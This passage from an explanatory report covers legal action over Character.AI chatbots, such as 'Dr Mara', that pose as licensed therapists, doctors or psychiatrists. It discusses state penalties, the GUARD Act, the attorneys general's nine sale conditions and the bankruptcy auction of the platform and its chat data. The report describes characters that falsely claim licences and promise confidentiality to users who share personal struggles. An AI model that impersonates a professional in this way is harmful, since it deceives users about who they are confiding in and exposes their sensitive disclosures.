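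A daily penalty requires less proof, because the state needs to show only one false claim for each day. It also grows until the company fixes the problem, and would reach almost $5.5 million after a year. A penalty for each false claim reflects the harm better, but the state would need the company's chat records to count the claims. Judges can set either penalty well below the maximum.

These sums would have been significant for Character.AI, which was losing money every month, but Meta could pay them easily. For a company of Meta's size, an order to test its characters and report the results would probably have more effect than a fine.

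The new laws are largely untested. In mid-2026 the law firm Dechert wrote that it "remains to be seen" how they would work in litigation, and Pennsylvania based the best-known case on a much older licensing law. Pennsylvania may have chosen the older law partly because it already covers false claims by anyone, whereas a state that relies on a new statute must first establish what its definitions mean.

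### The GUARD Act

The bill in Congress closest to this problem is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. Most of it concerns children, and it would bar AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

As introduced, the bill would also prohibit any chatbot from claiming, directly or indirectly, to be a licensed professional such as a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Chatbots would have to tell users at regular intervals that they aren't human and don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The maximum penalty would be $100,000.

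A national rule like this would spare platforms from applying different state rules to the same character. Dr Mara talks to people everywhere, and a platform currently has to know which state a user is in to determine whether the character may call itself a psychiatrist, offer therapy or do neither. The bill would also cover lawyers, whom AB 489 leaves out. But its phrase "directly or indirectly" could include a good deal of fiction. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

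### The states' conditions for the sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy gave the states another chance to get what they had failed to negotiate. On 14 October 2026, two days after the company filed, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia submitted a notice to the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's account of it lists the conditions they wanted any buyer to accept:

1. age checks that don't rely only on the birth date a user gives;
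2. limits on open-ended chat for minors;
3. removal of characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys;
4. safeguards for users in crisis;
5. a privacy programme;
6. advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices;
7. no use of chats to train models beyond what users and parents validly agreed to;
8. a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale;
9. no misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human.

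The third condition directly addresses professional impersonation. It goes further than Pennsylvania's suit because it covers lawyers and therapists as well as doctors. It would also apply to the whole platform, which avoids deleting one character while leaving thousands like it.

The condition has the same weakness as a ban on job titles, because a buyer could clear the listings and report that it had complied while other characters kept claiming licences in chats. The condition would work better if the buyer also had to test for such claims.

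The states had good reason to ask early, because they lose much of their bargaining power once a sale closes and the seller no longer needs a court's approval. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) announced the notice and alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had posed as licensed professionals. Nguyen's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) reports that Oregon Attorney General Dan Rayfield wanted to make sure that the company "remains accountable".

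But the notice didn't bind anyone. It set out the states' concerns and reserved their right to object later. On 5 November the company filed a 48-page model contract for buyers of the app. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) found that the contract contained none of the nine conditions. Under its terms, buyers would take the assets "as is", and investigations by attorneys general wouldn't count as a serious adverse change in the business. This makes it harder for a buyer to back out because of an investigation.

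The conditions can still apply after a sale, because the judge's order approving it can impose terms that the contract leaves out. The court could then enforce those terms against the buyer.

### The bidder and the chats

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app, offering $10 million. The company was incorporated in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI named it as the opening bidder. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the deal put no privacy limits on the buyer.

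Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge allowed the bid to open the auction only if the company disclosed the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Regulators need this information because, if Dr Mara claims to hold a licence in January, a state has to know whom to sue and whether that company has any money.

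In November, 41 states and the District of Columbia formally objected to the sale. Pennsylvania and Kentucky were among them. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* does not include Texas, so the Texas investigation may proceed separately.

Therapist characters were part of the argument about privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the attorneys general's account, in which users had shared personal thoughts with characters posing as a "therapist" and a "physician". The company's records linked each chat to the user's profile and included risk scores for users it had flagged. A person who believed a fake psychiatrist's promise of confidentiality could therefore find that an unfamiliar company owned a record of their depression linked to their account.

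Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. If Character.AI trained its models on chats it had no right to use, a buyer of the models would benefit from those chats even if it never opened one. The counterargument is that a platform loses users and staff while it waits, so a long pause could leave less money for the company's creditors, possibly including people it harmed.

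The court ordered an independent ombudsman to review any sale that involves user accounts or chats, according to a statement from North Carolina's attorney general described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The ombudsman can advise the judge on how the sale would affect users' privacy, but the judge decides. Privacy is only part of the problem, and a data expert won't necessarily look at whether characters claim to be doctors.

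### The winning bid

The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the brand and the models with a bid of "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International reports that $24.7 million of the bid was cash, which leaves more than $7 million in other forms. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder if the deal falls through.

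Disney won a separate lot for $20 million. It gets some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Harrison Dupré reports that Disney has also said it will hire most of the workforce. The hiring could matter more for Dr Mara than the price, because if the moderators and safety engineers leave too, the new owner will have to rebuild those teams while running a platform with millions of characters.

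Character.AI disputes that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, and that the buyer won't receive any data from under-18 accounts. The exclusion is a concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. The states had already warned that poor age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably led it to classify many children's data as adults' data.

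The announcement also says that the buyer is committed to the "high safety and privacy standards" that Character.AI has upheld, which is not very reassuring to a state that is suing over those standards. The announcement doesn't mention therapists, doctors or lawyers, or any of the states' nine conditions by name.

The bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, after the company moved the hearing from 3 and 4 December. He could make removing fake professionals a term of the sale. The states could then ask the court to enforce that term without first proving that a character had practised medicine. Without it, they would have to start again with the new owner under the same licensing, consumer and chatbot laws.
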